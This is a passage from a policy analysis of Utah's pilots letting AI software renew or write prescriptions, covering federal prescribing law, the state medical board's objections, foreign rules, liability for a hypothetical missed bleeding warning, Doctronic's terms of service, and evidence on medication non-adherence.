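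Utah's pilots don't fit this exemption well. As long as physicians approve every renewal, a company can at least argue that its software only advises them, although the chatbot also deals directly with the patient. That argument fails once renewals go straight to the pharmacy, because no physician reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. Nolla Health's acne app scores photographs of the patient's face, so it would probably fall outside the exemption even with two physicians checking every prescription.

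Doctronic's executives, however, told the Associated Press that they consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The best argument for this view is that the software carries out a protocol written by licensed physicians, much as a nurse gives vaccines under a doctor's standing order. But the nurse also has a licence and can refuse to give a vaccine that looks wrong for the patient.

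The argument is also incomplete, because if prescribing software belongs to medical practice, the state's licensing rules should govern it, yet Utah has agreed not to enforce several of them against Doctronic. Daniel Aaron, a physician who teaches law at the University of Utah, made this objection in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. He considers the software a device under federal law and said that neither federal nor state checks were being applied to it. This is slightly overstated, because Utah replaced the waived rules with contract conditions, but he is right that those conditions are no substitute for a federal assessment of the product.

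### What Utah can and cannot waive

A regulatory mitigation agreement can set rules aside. Under the Utah Code, it may also lower civil fines or give the company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both the office and the head of the agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, must sign the agreement.

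Holland & Knight lists relief from parts of the medical and pharmacy practice acts, among other laws, for the three pilots approved in October 2026. August AI's agreement also covers nursing and telehealth rules, while Expect Fitness's covers physical therapy. The relief applies to the named company and certain affiliated clinicians, and only for the service described. For example, the state could enforce its ordinary rules if Nolla's app prescribed an oral antibiotic for acne.

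| Law | Can Utah set it aside for a pilot? |
|---|---|
| State rules on unlicensed practice and professional conduct | Yes, for the named company and service |
| State pharmacy and telehealth rules | Yes, where the agreement lists them |
| Federal requirement for a prescription | No |
| Federal rules on controlled medicines | No |
| FDA authority over medical devices | No |

The federal prescription requirement is the least discussed of these limits and could become the most awkward. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. Refills need the prescriber's authorisation. Utah can decide whom to license, but the state's AI office says its agreements do not license any AI company to practise a profession, so the prescription has to count as the physician's.

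The office says a licensed physician approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". This is clearly true in phase one, because a physician reads the case. Later, the approval consists of having set or accepted the protocol in advance. HealthDay reported that Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, said each prescription would carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it.

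A court might accept approval by protocol, since doctors already authorise some care through standing orders. It might instead hold that a prescription requires a practitioner to decide about the individual patient. In that case, the later phases would break federal law regardless of which state rules Utah waived. A pharmacist who filled such a prescription could also face federal enforcement, because the state's agreement offers no protection against it.

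The pilots avoid the rules on controlled medicines by excluding those medicines. Federal law controls some products containing the barbiturate butalbital and exempts others, so Doctronic's original list could include an exempt one without breaching the exclusion. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed it, along with the heart rhythm drug flecainide. Some accounts mention only one of the two deletions.

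Utah's permission is also temporary. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions. The office can also end an agreement at any time, for any reason. It says its main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the state should change a rule, and that only the legislature or the responsible agency can make the change permanent.

### The FDA and Congress

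In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and that it was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. The spokesperson didn't address whether Doctronic's software needs authorisation, and the company's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought it. The Associated Press described the FDA's approach to medical AI as hands-off, at least under the current administration.

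The FDA can decline to enforce a law without deciding that the law doesn't apply. It could classify the software as a device next year and require evidence that the company never collected. That possibility gives a careful company some reason to run proper studies now, but it does little for patients in the meantime.

The FDA and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, are running schemes called TEMPO and ACCESS that gather evidence on health technology as patients use it. Holland & Knight point out that these schemes largely do not address who may deliver care and under what supervision.

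The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a practitioner under the federal prescription requirement if the state concerned authorises it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the product. This would close the gap in which Doctronic operates, because a company could no longer cite state permission as a reason to avoid the FDA, or FDA authorisation as a reason to avoid the state. The AI would also no longer need to prescribe under a physician's name. The bill lets the state and the FDA decide how much human review to require, so a permissive state could approve a system with very little.

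ADVOCATE, a programme at the federal health research agency ARPA-H, aims to develop an AI agent that can help manage heart disease around the clock and to obtain FDA authorisation for it. A second AI system would supervise the agent. If the programme succeeds, the FDA would have an example of what to require of such software, but that success would not by itself authorise the agent to prescribe in any state.

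### How other states are responding

Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, according to the Associated Press, while legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. A licence would be a larger step than Utah's pilots because it would apply to a class of services and wouldn't end when a pilot does.

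Washington's medical commission, by contrast, is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *Session 2 AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). The same presentation reports that a national coalition is preparing bills for the 2027 legislative sessions to create sandboxes, which are programmes like Utah's in which the state relaxes rules for a supervised trial. Proposals in Congress to restrict state regulation of AI could disrupt either approach.

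Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. The state's AI office denies this, but in its slides for the medical board, the state listed "physician licensure" as one of four long-term models for regulating medical AI. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle enforcement afterwards. The other three models are practice under a physician's oversight, a framework based on clinical trials, and monitoring of the software throughout its life.

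### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board had no say in the Doctronic agreement. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the program from news of its launch in January 2026. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, attended the board's March meeting. KUER reported that several members objected to the company renewing prescriptions without seeing patients and called this practising medicine without a licence. Boyd told them that individual physicians couldn't opt out, because the service was for patients to choose. A doctor who wants to see a patient before renewing a drug therefore can't stop the patient from using Doctronic instead.

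In a letter on 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who are not reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect the public.

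Eleven of the 14 members signed, eight of them physicians and three physician assistants. The two public members did not. The published minutes don't give their reasons, though the split might suggest that the dispute was about professional territory.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, replying that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the plan included many of their changes. It denied any financial interest in the outcome and described the board as an advisory body. The department separately told KUER that state law did not require it to consult the board.

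The reply included a procedural objection in a footnote. Utah's open-meetings law requires public bodies to deliberate and act in public, but the board had written its letter outside a meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board responded on 21 May by voting unanimously to ratify the letter, at a meeting where both public members explained why they hadn't signed it. The board then voted unanimously for a joint meeting with the AI office.

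That meeting took place on 18 June. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that representatives of the national Federation of State Medical Boards told members that its guidance covers AI as a tool to assist clinicians. The federation had written nothing for autonomous use. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had begun with how to do this rather than whether to do it.

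Those at the meeting also discussed a joint group to review pilots. The State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of slides in the board's files, proposes that such a group examine each pilot's scope and its evidence on competence and monitoring, then make recommendations to the board. The board set up an AI Working Group, and by September the Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) included an update from it. The AI office now presents proposals to the group for feedback.

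The dispute had spread beyond Utah. On 30 July, in Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), 11 organisations asked the federation to press state boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety. Hooper Lundy's law firm note *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) had already suggested that Arizona, Delaware and Texas could see similar conflicts between agencies.

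The board had more influence by October. Nolla was the first company to meet with the board before winning approval, according to the Los Angeles Times report that HealthDay summarised, and as a result the board chose the physician who oversees Nolla's reviews. The board can now comment before a launch and has a representative in one pilot. It still can't veto an agreement, because that power belongs to the licensing division.

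### Is renewal a medical judgement?

The board's claim that every refill requires reassessment is too broad. For most medicines that aren't controlled, a doctor can authorise several refills on one prescription, and the patient then collects them for months without anyone in the doctor's office reviewing her case. The claim is stronger for renewals, because when the authorised refills run out, the law requires a prescriber to decide whether treatment should continue.

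In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron gives an example of how renewing a prescription can require a diagnosis. A patient who comes in for a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Software can ask about rashes, but a patient who answers "yes" then needs a diagnosis, because many rashes are unrelated to the drug.

Utah has described prescription renewal by AI in incompatible ways. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page about the pilot calls renewals routine and "administrative work", but the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement said the pilot allowed AI to take part legally in "medical decision-making". The second description fits the law better, because the company wouldn't have needed relief from rules on medical practice if renewal were clerical.

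Results from the pilot support this. Physicians wanted something more before renewal in roughly a quarter of the requests from the first five months. The rest apparently needed little judgement, but someone or something had to tell the two groups apart, which is the medical part of the job.

Accepting this leaves open whether software may do it. Legislatures have repeatedly given nurses, pharmacists and physician assistants tasks that once belonged to doctors, because training and evidence showed they could do them safely. The useful question is what evidence the state should require before allowing software to do such tasks. In the Associated Press report, Bressman argues that Utah should have required data on renewals before launch. Doctronic's main published study at the time covered urgent-care visits, not renewals.

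John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, worried about where renewals would lead and asked in a Wall Street Journal interview whether diagnostic tests would come next (quoted in Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). He was right to expect expansion. Within nine months of announcing the renewal pilot, Utah had approved Nolla, which diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription. But a sequence of trials is a slippery slope only if each approval makes the next one easier regardless of the results. When Utah approved Nolla, Doctronic's renewal pilot was still in its first phase, according to press reports that autumn, so evidence from autonomous renewals can't have informed the decision.

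### Can non-physicians supervise a medical pilot?

The Associated Press reported in July that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the renewal program. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argued that a technology office should defer to the medical board on medical practice and patient safety.

The AI office takes clinical advice. The State of Utah slides give a partial list of 12 healthcare advisers, including five people with medical degrees, a pharmacist and a physician assistant. The list also includes a partner at a venture capital firm and Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who has criticised the pilot. It is unclear what the outside reviewers concluded about Doctronic. KUER noted that the state's letter to the board didn't include their conclusions, and the department didn't immediately answer KUER's questions. A review that produced many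 changes may have ended in approval or in a warning that the plan still wasn't ready.

The office can also oversee pilots in ways a licensing board can't easily match. It receives monthly performance figures and has a statutory duty to audit companies during a pilot. In the acne and physical therapy pilots, a severe adverse event requires an immediate pause and a return to full physician review. Licensing boards are better suited to judging one clinician's conduct after a complaint than to estimating how often a program goes wrong across thousands of patients. Utah's board meets about every two months, and the AI office has asked the board to help with about 40 new pilot proposals.

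Whether flecainide belongs on a list for automatic renewal is a clinical question about heart disease, and the state removed the drug only after the pilot had begun. Board members had raised concerns about specific medicines in March. The sources don't show that these concerns led to the removal, but the state could have asked the board members in 2025 with little effort.

The office changed another term that the board would have had good reason to question. Doctronic must now reach the threshold of 250 separately for each group of drugs before leaving prior review, and the office must still approve the move. Renewals of common blood pressure tablets therefore no longer count towards lighter checks for anticoagulants.

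Both sides have interests that could bias them. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute told the Associated Press that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Smith and his colleagues may well have such fears, but renewing a blood thinner for someone with a new stomach ulcer is just as risky whatever their motives. The AI office has a mandate to foster innovation as well as protect the public. The state denies having a financial interest, but officials who launched a pioneering program may still want it to succeed.

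A better division would let the office measure performance while clinicians independent of the company set the drug list and the escalation triggers and decide whether a pilot may reduce review. The working group comes close to this on the drug list and the triggers, but its advice isn't binding. Nolla's board-chosen physician is a stronger safeguard because that person sees how the reviews are going, not only the proposal.

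### Rules in China, India, Britain and the European Union

China's 2022 rules on internet diagnosis require the attending doctor to issue the prescription personally and explicitly forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. They also forbid services from giving patients medicine before a doctor has prescribed it. Separate rules from 2018 limit online diagnosis to follow-up visits for common and chronic diseases. Nolla's service would therefore break Chinese rules by treating new patients online and by letting software write prescriptions. The ban on AI-generated prescriptions might even cover a draft that a doctor then signs, depending on how strictly officials interpret "automatically generate".

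India's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* of 2020 bar AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicines, but allow them to support a doctor's evaluation and diagnosis. The doctor must communicate directly with the patient and deliver the final prescription. At AkosMD's clinic near Delhi, a remote doctor who speaks to the patient before confirming the software's plan can comply, but a doctor who approves it from a queue, as Utah's reviewers do, would not.

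British law has much the same effect without mentioning AI. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 require a prescription signed by an "appropriate practitioner", a category that includes doctors, dentists and suitably qualified nurses and pharmacists, but not software. A written instruction called a patient group direction can authorise the supply of some medicines without individual prescriptions, but a registered health professional must still assess the patient against it. Prescribing software that qualifies as a medical device comes under separate regulations, so a British company would need both product approval and a change in prescribing law.

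Britain's rules for online pharmacies also address a weakness in Utah's design. In 2025 the General Pharmaceutical Council, the pharmacy regulator, issued guidance that prescribers shouldn't rely on a questionnaire alone for certain higher-risk medicines. For weight-loss drugs, someone must independently verify the patient's weight, height or body mass index, for instance by video or from medical records. Applying the same principle to lisinopril would require a laboratory kidney result, not just the patient's word that she had the test.

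The European Union divides the subject between EU and national law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An outside body must assess devices in all three classes. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and adds duties on data, record-keeping and human oversight.

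A certificate under these rules would let a company sell its software across the EU, but it wouldn't make the software a prescriber. EU law on cross-border care defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession who is legally entitled to issue it, and each country decides which professions qualify. A Utah-style pilot would therefore need a national exemption as well as the certificate, and pharmacies in other member states would have no duty to honour its prescriptions.

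China's ban and India's requirement of direct contact rule out autonomous prescribing. But allowing only people to prescribe does not ensure that they read the case, as the pace of Ping An's consultations suggests. A regulator that wants doctors to review cases carefully also has to examine how they do it.

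## Responsibility when a patient is harmed

One reason to license prescribers is to make someone answerable for a bad prescription. The patient may want an explanation of what went wrong, or compensation for his losses. A licensing body may want to discipline a careless clinician. Someone also needs the power to stop the service before it harms anyone else. People call all of these accountability, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. A company that settles a claim confidentially compensates the patient without publicly explaining what happened, and suspending a doctor's licence doesn't correct the software she supervised.

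In Utah's pilot with Doctronic, different bodies hold the powers to respond when a patient is harmed. Doctronic has to report errors to the state, and courts or arbitrators decide on compensation. The licensing division disciplines clinicians, though it has agreed not to in some circumstances. The state's AI office can end the agreement at any time. That would stop new renewals, but some patients would still have up to 90 days of tablets at home, so someone would also have to contact them.

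### A renewed blood thinner and a bleed

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Alan Smith of Utah's medical board raises the difficult case of a patient on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding.

Suppose a 70-year-old man has taken apixaban for two years because of an irregular heartbeat. When he asks for a renewal, he tells the chatbot that his stools have been black for a week, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. The software should escalate his case, but it renews the prescription. Ten days later he is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer, and he loses two months' income.

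Apixaban causes bleeding in some patients even when prescribed correctly, so the bleed alone wouldn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The patient's case is much stronger because the transcript mentions his black stools.

### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim, the man would have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured him as a result. If the defendant is a clinician, the claim is called malpractice, and the test is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done in the same situation. Most doctors would investigate black stools before renewing an anticoagulant, so he could probably prove carelessness.

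Causation would be harder to prove. If the patient still had two weeks of old tablets when he bled, he hadn't opened the new bottle, so the renewal didn't change what he took. He would have to argue that a careful prescriber would have told him to stop taking the old tablets and get help.

Software can't be negligent in law, so a harmed patient would have to sue a person or company. He could argue that Doctronic tested its software badly, or that the company should meet a doctor's standard because its software does a doctor's job. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supported the second argument in a May 2026 memo, which describes Doctronic as in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether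 the company will have the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. The American College of Physicians also called liability for AI prescription renewals unresolved.

Hooper Lundy quote the AI office as finding that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care", but a court can reach its own conclusion about one patient's care despite the state's approval. Holland & Knight note that the agreements for the three newer pilots neither shield the companies and their clinicians from liability nor change the professional standard of care.

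Product liability covers defects such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, though design claims often depend on whether a safer design was practical. A safer design was practical in this case, because a fixed rule could send every mention of black stools to a physician. The AI office proposed such a rule in its May memo.

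Product liability law developed around physical goods, and American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. Doctronic could argue that renewing a prescription is medical care, which is a service. In the European Union, a revised directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Who might answer for the bleed

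| Who | Main argument against them | How the amount of review matters |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software ignored a warning sign | With prior review, it can point to the physician's approval; with sample review or none, it can't |
| Physician | Approved the renewal with black stools in the file | With sample review or none, the argument is only about lending a name or approving a poor protocol |
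| Original prescriber | Knew about the ulcer and didn't warn him | Very little |
| Pharmacist | Missed a dangerous combination in the pharmacy's own records | With sample review or none, may be the only clinician who could have stopped the medicine |
| Booth owner | Supplied faulty equipment or the wrong pack | Very little |
| State | Approved an unsafe pilot | Very little, because states are usually immune from such claims |

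The original prescriber may not know that Doctronic renewed the drug. Doctronic's patients use their own devices, so no booth owner is involved. If a similar service operated from a booth, the booth's owner could be responsible for a machine that released the wrong tablets, but probably not for a medical decision made by another company's software.

When physicians review only a sample of cases, a case that none of them read can still lead to a strong claim. If last month's sample included two other patients whose warning signs the software had ignored, Doctronic and its physicians knew or should have known about the fault, and they let the renewals continue.

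### Doctronic's terms of service

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic leaves patients' legal remedies intact and requires the company to cover claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from the pilot. But patients' rights also depend on the terms they accepted when they signed up. In its May memo, the office objected that these terms were inconsistent with the pilot. The terms stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

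At $4 a renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the liability cap above $200. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* now lists no renewal fee. American courts often refuse to enforce advance waivers of liability for medical negligence, so a court might not have enforced the cap, but an injured patient could still have read it and decided that suing was pointless.

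The office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and exempt renewal claims from the cap. Doctronic made all three changes. They were in a revised version of its *Terms of Service* on a company web address by 27 June 2026 and remain in the November version.

Doctronic also narrowed a clause that the office had flagged for revision. The clause forbids users to rely on the software's output without prompt review by a physician, and it now applies only to the free chatbot. If applied to renewals, it could have put a patient in breach for taking his tablets before a doctor had read his case, even though the later phases are supposed to work that way.

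The new terms still limit what patients can recover. For renewal claims, Doctronic's total liability can't exceed the limits of the insurance that it or its affiliated medical practices hold, and the terms don't state those limits. A limit shared across claims is a particular problem for software, because it can repeat one error across many patients. Suppose the policy pays at most $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. That would be more than enough for one man with a bleeding ulcer, but if the same software error injured ten patients who each lost $600,000, their losses would come to $6 million and the company would owe them only half.

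The terms also exclude "consequential" damages, and Utah renewals are exempt only from the $200 cap. Doctronic might argue that the man's two months of lost income are a consequential loss. The exclusion applies only as far as the law allows, so he might still recover the money, but he would have to argue for it.

Patients don't normally have to cover Doctronic's costs in a renewal claim, but they may have to if the claim arises from information they knew was false or materially incomplete. For example, if a man deliberately left out his daily ibuprofen to get his tablets faster and then had a bleed, Doctronic could argue that he should cover its costs.

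The AI office requested changes in May, but none to the arbitration clause. Under that clause, patients must try to settle a dispute informally for 30 days before taking it to a single private arbitrator instead of a jury, and they can't join a class action. Small claims are exempt. Patients can opt out of arbitration by sending written notice within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms, but few are likely to do so before anything has gone wrong.

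An arbitrator can award compensation, so the promise to leave remedies intact holds in a narrow sense. But arbitration usually produces no public judgment that other patients can rely on. If most claims go to arbitration, the courts will take longer to answer Mello's question about the company's responsibility.

### The malpractice policy

Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). Company officials said the policy was meant to hold the technology to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. But courts set that standard, and the policy only determines who pays.

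The insurance policy is still valuable because a young company might not be able to pay a large claim itself, and an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to examine the escalation rules. But it is unclear from Doctronic's public descriptions whether the policy covers renewals that no physician has reviewed. The state could ask to see the policy before it allows Doctronic to renew prescriptions without a physician's prior review.

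### A doctor's name on an unread prescription

In Nolla Health's acne pilot, the prescription record shows that AI initiated the order. Holland & Knight report that the record also includes the overseeing prescriber's National Provider Identifier, which identifies an individual clinician in American health records and billing. A pharmacist therefore knows whom to call, and an investigator can find every prescription issued under that number.

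Under Doctronic's terms, a physician is the named prescriber for each renewal "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal", and each renewal is that physician's practice of medicine. But a notice on Doctronic's website in June described Doctronic as an AI doctor that "does not practice medicine". Both statements can be true only if the physician is practising medicine while the software handles the case without her.

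It seems unfair to blame the clinician for the bleed. Nobody showed her the transcript, so she had no chance to notice the black stools. Punishing her wouldn't correct the software, and it could let the company rely on her licence instead of testing the software better. Prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues also assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals.

A licensing body can discipline only people with a licence, so it would have nobody to discipline if no prescription carried a physician's name. A physician who could lose her licence has a reason to read the protocol before putting her name to it, to ask what the software does when a patient reports black stools, and to quit if the company ignores her concerns.

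Utah's agreement undermines this justification for naming a physician, because it exempts Doctronic's named prescribers from discipline. The man can still sue the physician over a renewal she never read, but the licensing division won't discipline her for it as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Naming her helps with compensation and with tracing prescriptions, but the state has given up the sanction that would have made her careful.

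The waiver may discourage physicians from reading cases. It covers clinicians who act "solely by being the named prescriber", so a physician who reads the file and misses the black stools may fall outside it. She would risk discipline she could have avoided by never opening the file. The waiver is also limited to clinicians who work for Doctronic, so the pharmacist who dispensed the apixaban can still be disciplined as usual.

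A fairer rule would hold people responsible for what they controlled. The named physician would be responsible for the protocol, the number of prescriptions she agreed to cover, and acting on problems found in earlier samples. The company would be responsible for the software's mistake in the man's case. The prescription record should also show whether a clinician read the case before release, because an identifier alone doesn't show this.

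### What reports, complaints and logs can reveal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The company could easily remain unaware of the man's bleed unless he complained, because the hospital doctors treating him might not know which service renewed his apixaban. The agreement sets no deadline for these reports, whereas Nolla has 24 hours to report. Doctronic would probably find out about many more problems if it messaged every patient a month after renewal to ask about hospital visits.

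A regulator also needs to know how many injuries to expect. Trials suggest that roughly 2% of patients on apixaban have a major bleed each year. If 1,000 patients renewed their prescriptions for 90 days, about five would have a major bleed even with careful prescribing. Five reports would therefore not show that the software was unsafe, and no reports would suggest that the company wasn't hearing about injuries.

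Patients can complain to Doctronic or to the AI office, and Doctronic must pass on any complaints it receives. Complaints are a good way to find long delays or wrong drugs, but patients are unlikely to complain about a missed blood test if they didn't know they needed one. The terms for Doctronic's video visits mention complaints to the professional licensing board, while the terms for renewals direct patients to the AI office. Patients can still complain to the licensing authorities about a renewal, but fewer will probably think to do so.

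Decision logs are the most useful source of evidence after an injury. Doctronic must log every decision point and make the logs available for review. Investigators could search them for every other patient who mentioned black stools and still got a renewal, then phone those patients the same day. The logs would also be the man's best evidence in a negligence claim. What he typed is more reliable evidence than any reasoning the model recorded, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with its decision.

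The agreement doesn't require the logs to identify which version of the model handled a case. Without this information, investigators may be unable to reproduce the error or tell whether an update has fixed it. The agreement also sets no minimum period for keeping the logs, although patients may sue years later. It limits the storage of patient data to what continuity of care and quality assurance require. This protects privacy, but the state should make sure the evidence is kept for at least as long as patients have to bring a claim.

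The man may have a harder time getting an explanation than the state would, because Doctronic doesn't have to give him a medical record. But the agreement doesn't waive any privacy law, and federal law generally lets patients obtain their own health information, so he could probably request the transcript under that law.

Before renewing a prescription, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, how to contact the company, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. It doesn't have to tell them whether a physician will read their request before the pharmacy receives it. A patient who sees a doctor's name on the bottle may assume that the doctor read the request. From the second phase, Doctronic has to measure how often patients ask for a physician, so the state could test whether more patients ask when the notice makes clear that only the AI will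 read their request.

The state may be slow to learn about lawsuits. The agreement requires Doctronic to list legal action against it in a final report, due within 30 days of the agreement's end. If the state grants the full one-year extension, that report isn't due until November 2027. It is also unclear whether a private arbitration counts as legal action. A duty to report every claim within a few days would be almost no burden on Doctronic.

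### Known injuries and claims

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incident after three months, based on what Doctronic and the public had told it. In June, Mello told Marketplace that the courts hadn't resolved the company's responsibility "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", and that there was little evidence that such claims were coming. Neither account mentions an injured patient, a lawsuit or a disciplinary case from the pilot, but neither covers the months since.

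This early record is weak evidence that the software is safe on its own, because physicians were still approving every renewal. Also, an injured patient might not connect a bleed with a renewal weeks earlier. The lack of disciplinary cases is the least informative part of the record, because the licensing division has agreed not to bring some cases.

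## Access to care weighed against quality

Strict checking can harm patients too. If a woman can't see a doctor for two months and runs out of blood pressure tablets, she may have a stroke, yet no prescriber has made a mistake and nobody will report an adverse event. The case for lighter oversight rests on four premises:

1. Many people can't get care when they need it.
2. Going without care harms them.
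3. Services like Doctronic's reach those people.
4. The fair comparison is with the care they would otherwise get, which may be none, rather than with a careful doctor.

If all four hold, a service that makes some mistakes could still do more good than harm.

### How many people lack a doctor

In its May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) estimated that 22.1% of adults in Utah had no primary care provider, and gave national figures of both 9.7% and about 25%. The two national figures seem to measure different things. The 9.7% comes from a federal report on whether adults have a usual place to go for care, and the 25% from a survey by KFF, a health research organisation, on whether they have a primary care doctor. Someone who always goes to the same clinic but sees whoever is on duty could count as having care in the federal report but not in the KFF survey.

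None of these figures shows how many people need a renewal and can't get one. KFF found that nearly half of adults under 30 have no primary care doctor, but few people of that age take long-term medicine. Anyone eligible for a renewal has found a prescriber at least once. The people Doctronic could help most are probably those who have lost their doctor, for example because they moved or the doctor retired. The memo mentions waits of several weeks or months for new-patient appointments in Utah.

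Primary care doctors and psychiatrists are scarce in Utah. In preliminary findings, the state's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR, 2026) estimated that the number of primary care physicians per head fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024, while the number of specialists rose by 18%. Federal projections in the same presentation put the supply of primary care physicians at 65% of what Utah needs, falling to 58% by 2038. Counting nurse practitioners and physician assistants raises the supply to 80% now and 83% in 2038. The outlook is worse for adult psychiatry, the field of Legion Health's pilot, where supply is projected to fall from 53% to 39%.

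The shortage is not always worst in the most remote counties. Remote San Juan County has 12 primary care physicians per 10,000 people, the highest ratio in the state, while Tooele County, which borders Salt Lake County, has three. The first premise is sound, but anyone planning a service to relieve the shortage needs to know which counties have it.

### Where the figure of 125,000 deaths comes from

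Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that missed medicines cause 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. The state's AI office used the same number in its memo, citing a 2014 review. Two papers on text-message refill services, *Improving Refill Adherence in Medicare Patients* and *Impact of Social Determinants of Health and Demographics on Refill Requests*, repeat it in their introductions. *Does Taking Prescription Medication as Prescribed Make a Difference*, in Pharmacy Times, attributes the number to the National Consumers League, an advocacy group.

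Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who co-founded a company that encourages people to take their medicine, tried to find the original source of an estimate of deaths from missed medicine. She describes the search in KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022). Each paper cited a different earlier one, and the trail ended at a federal report on causes of death that didn't mention missed medicine. The report drew on death certificates, where doctors can't enter missed medicine as a cause of death. Firlik used the number in her pitch to investors anyway, because her competitors and respected journals did. She has since stopped using it, although she suspects the true number is higher.

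The figure could still be roughly right, but nobody can check it, so it shouldn't influence how much error a regulator tolerates. *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States*, a modeling study, is more useful because it states what it counted. It attributes 37,000 deaths a year from coronary heart disease, about 8% of the total, to poor adherence to drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. This estimate doesn't contradict the larger figure, since it leaves out strokes and all other causes of death. It is also sensitive to assumptions about how many people miss their medicine.

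The model also undermines the financial argument. Pavelle says non-adherence, meaning not taking medicine as prescribed, costs the health system $100 billion a year. In the model, non-adherence adds $51.9 billion to other medical costs but saves $155.8 billion on drugs, in 2003 dollars. Better adherence would therefore make people healthier but increase health spending. Another common figure, $300 billion, is also weakly supported. Pharmacy Times' *What Is the True Cost of Medication Nonadherence* links it to a 2012 review that didn't analyse the cost itself, and notes that companies invested in improving adherence often repeat it.

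### Why people who take their tablets live longer

Estimates of the harm from missed medicine usually compare people who take their tablets with people who don't, and the two groups differ in other ways. *Adherence with Drug Therapy in Pregnancy* cites an analysis of 21 studies in which patients who took their medicine reliably had 44% lower odds of dying. But in *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy*, Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman describe eight trials in which patients who reliably took a placebo had 44% lower mortality than those who didn't. A placebo contains no drug that could prevent deaths, but people who take every tablet probably also eat better, smoke less and keep their appointments. Researchers call this the healthy adherer effect.

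The effect means that such comparisons exaggerate the harm from a gap in treatment, although randomised trials have shown that blood pressure tablets do prevent strokes. The same problem affects comparisons between places. *The Impact of Non-Adherence to Antihypertensive Drug Therapy* (Gardezi, Aitken and Jilani, 2023) found about seven more cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 adults for each percentage-point rise in non-adherence to blood pressure drugs. The study also used social and economic data, but places where people miss tablets may have worse health for reasons the data don't cover.

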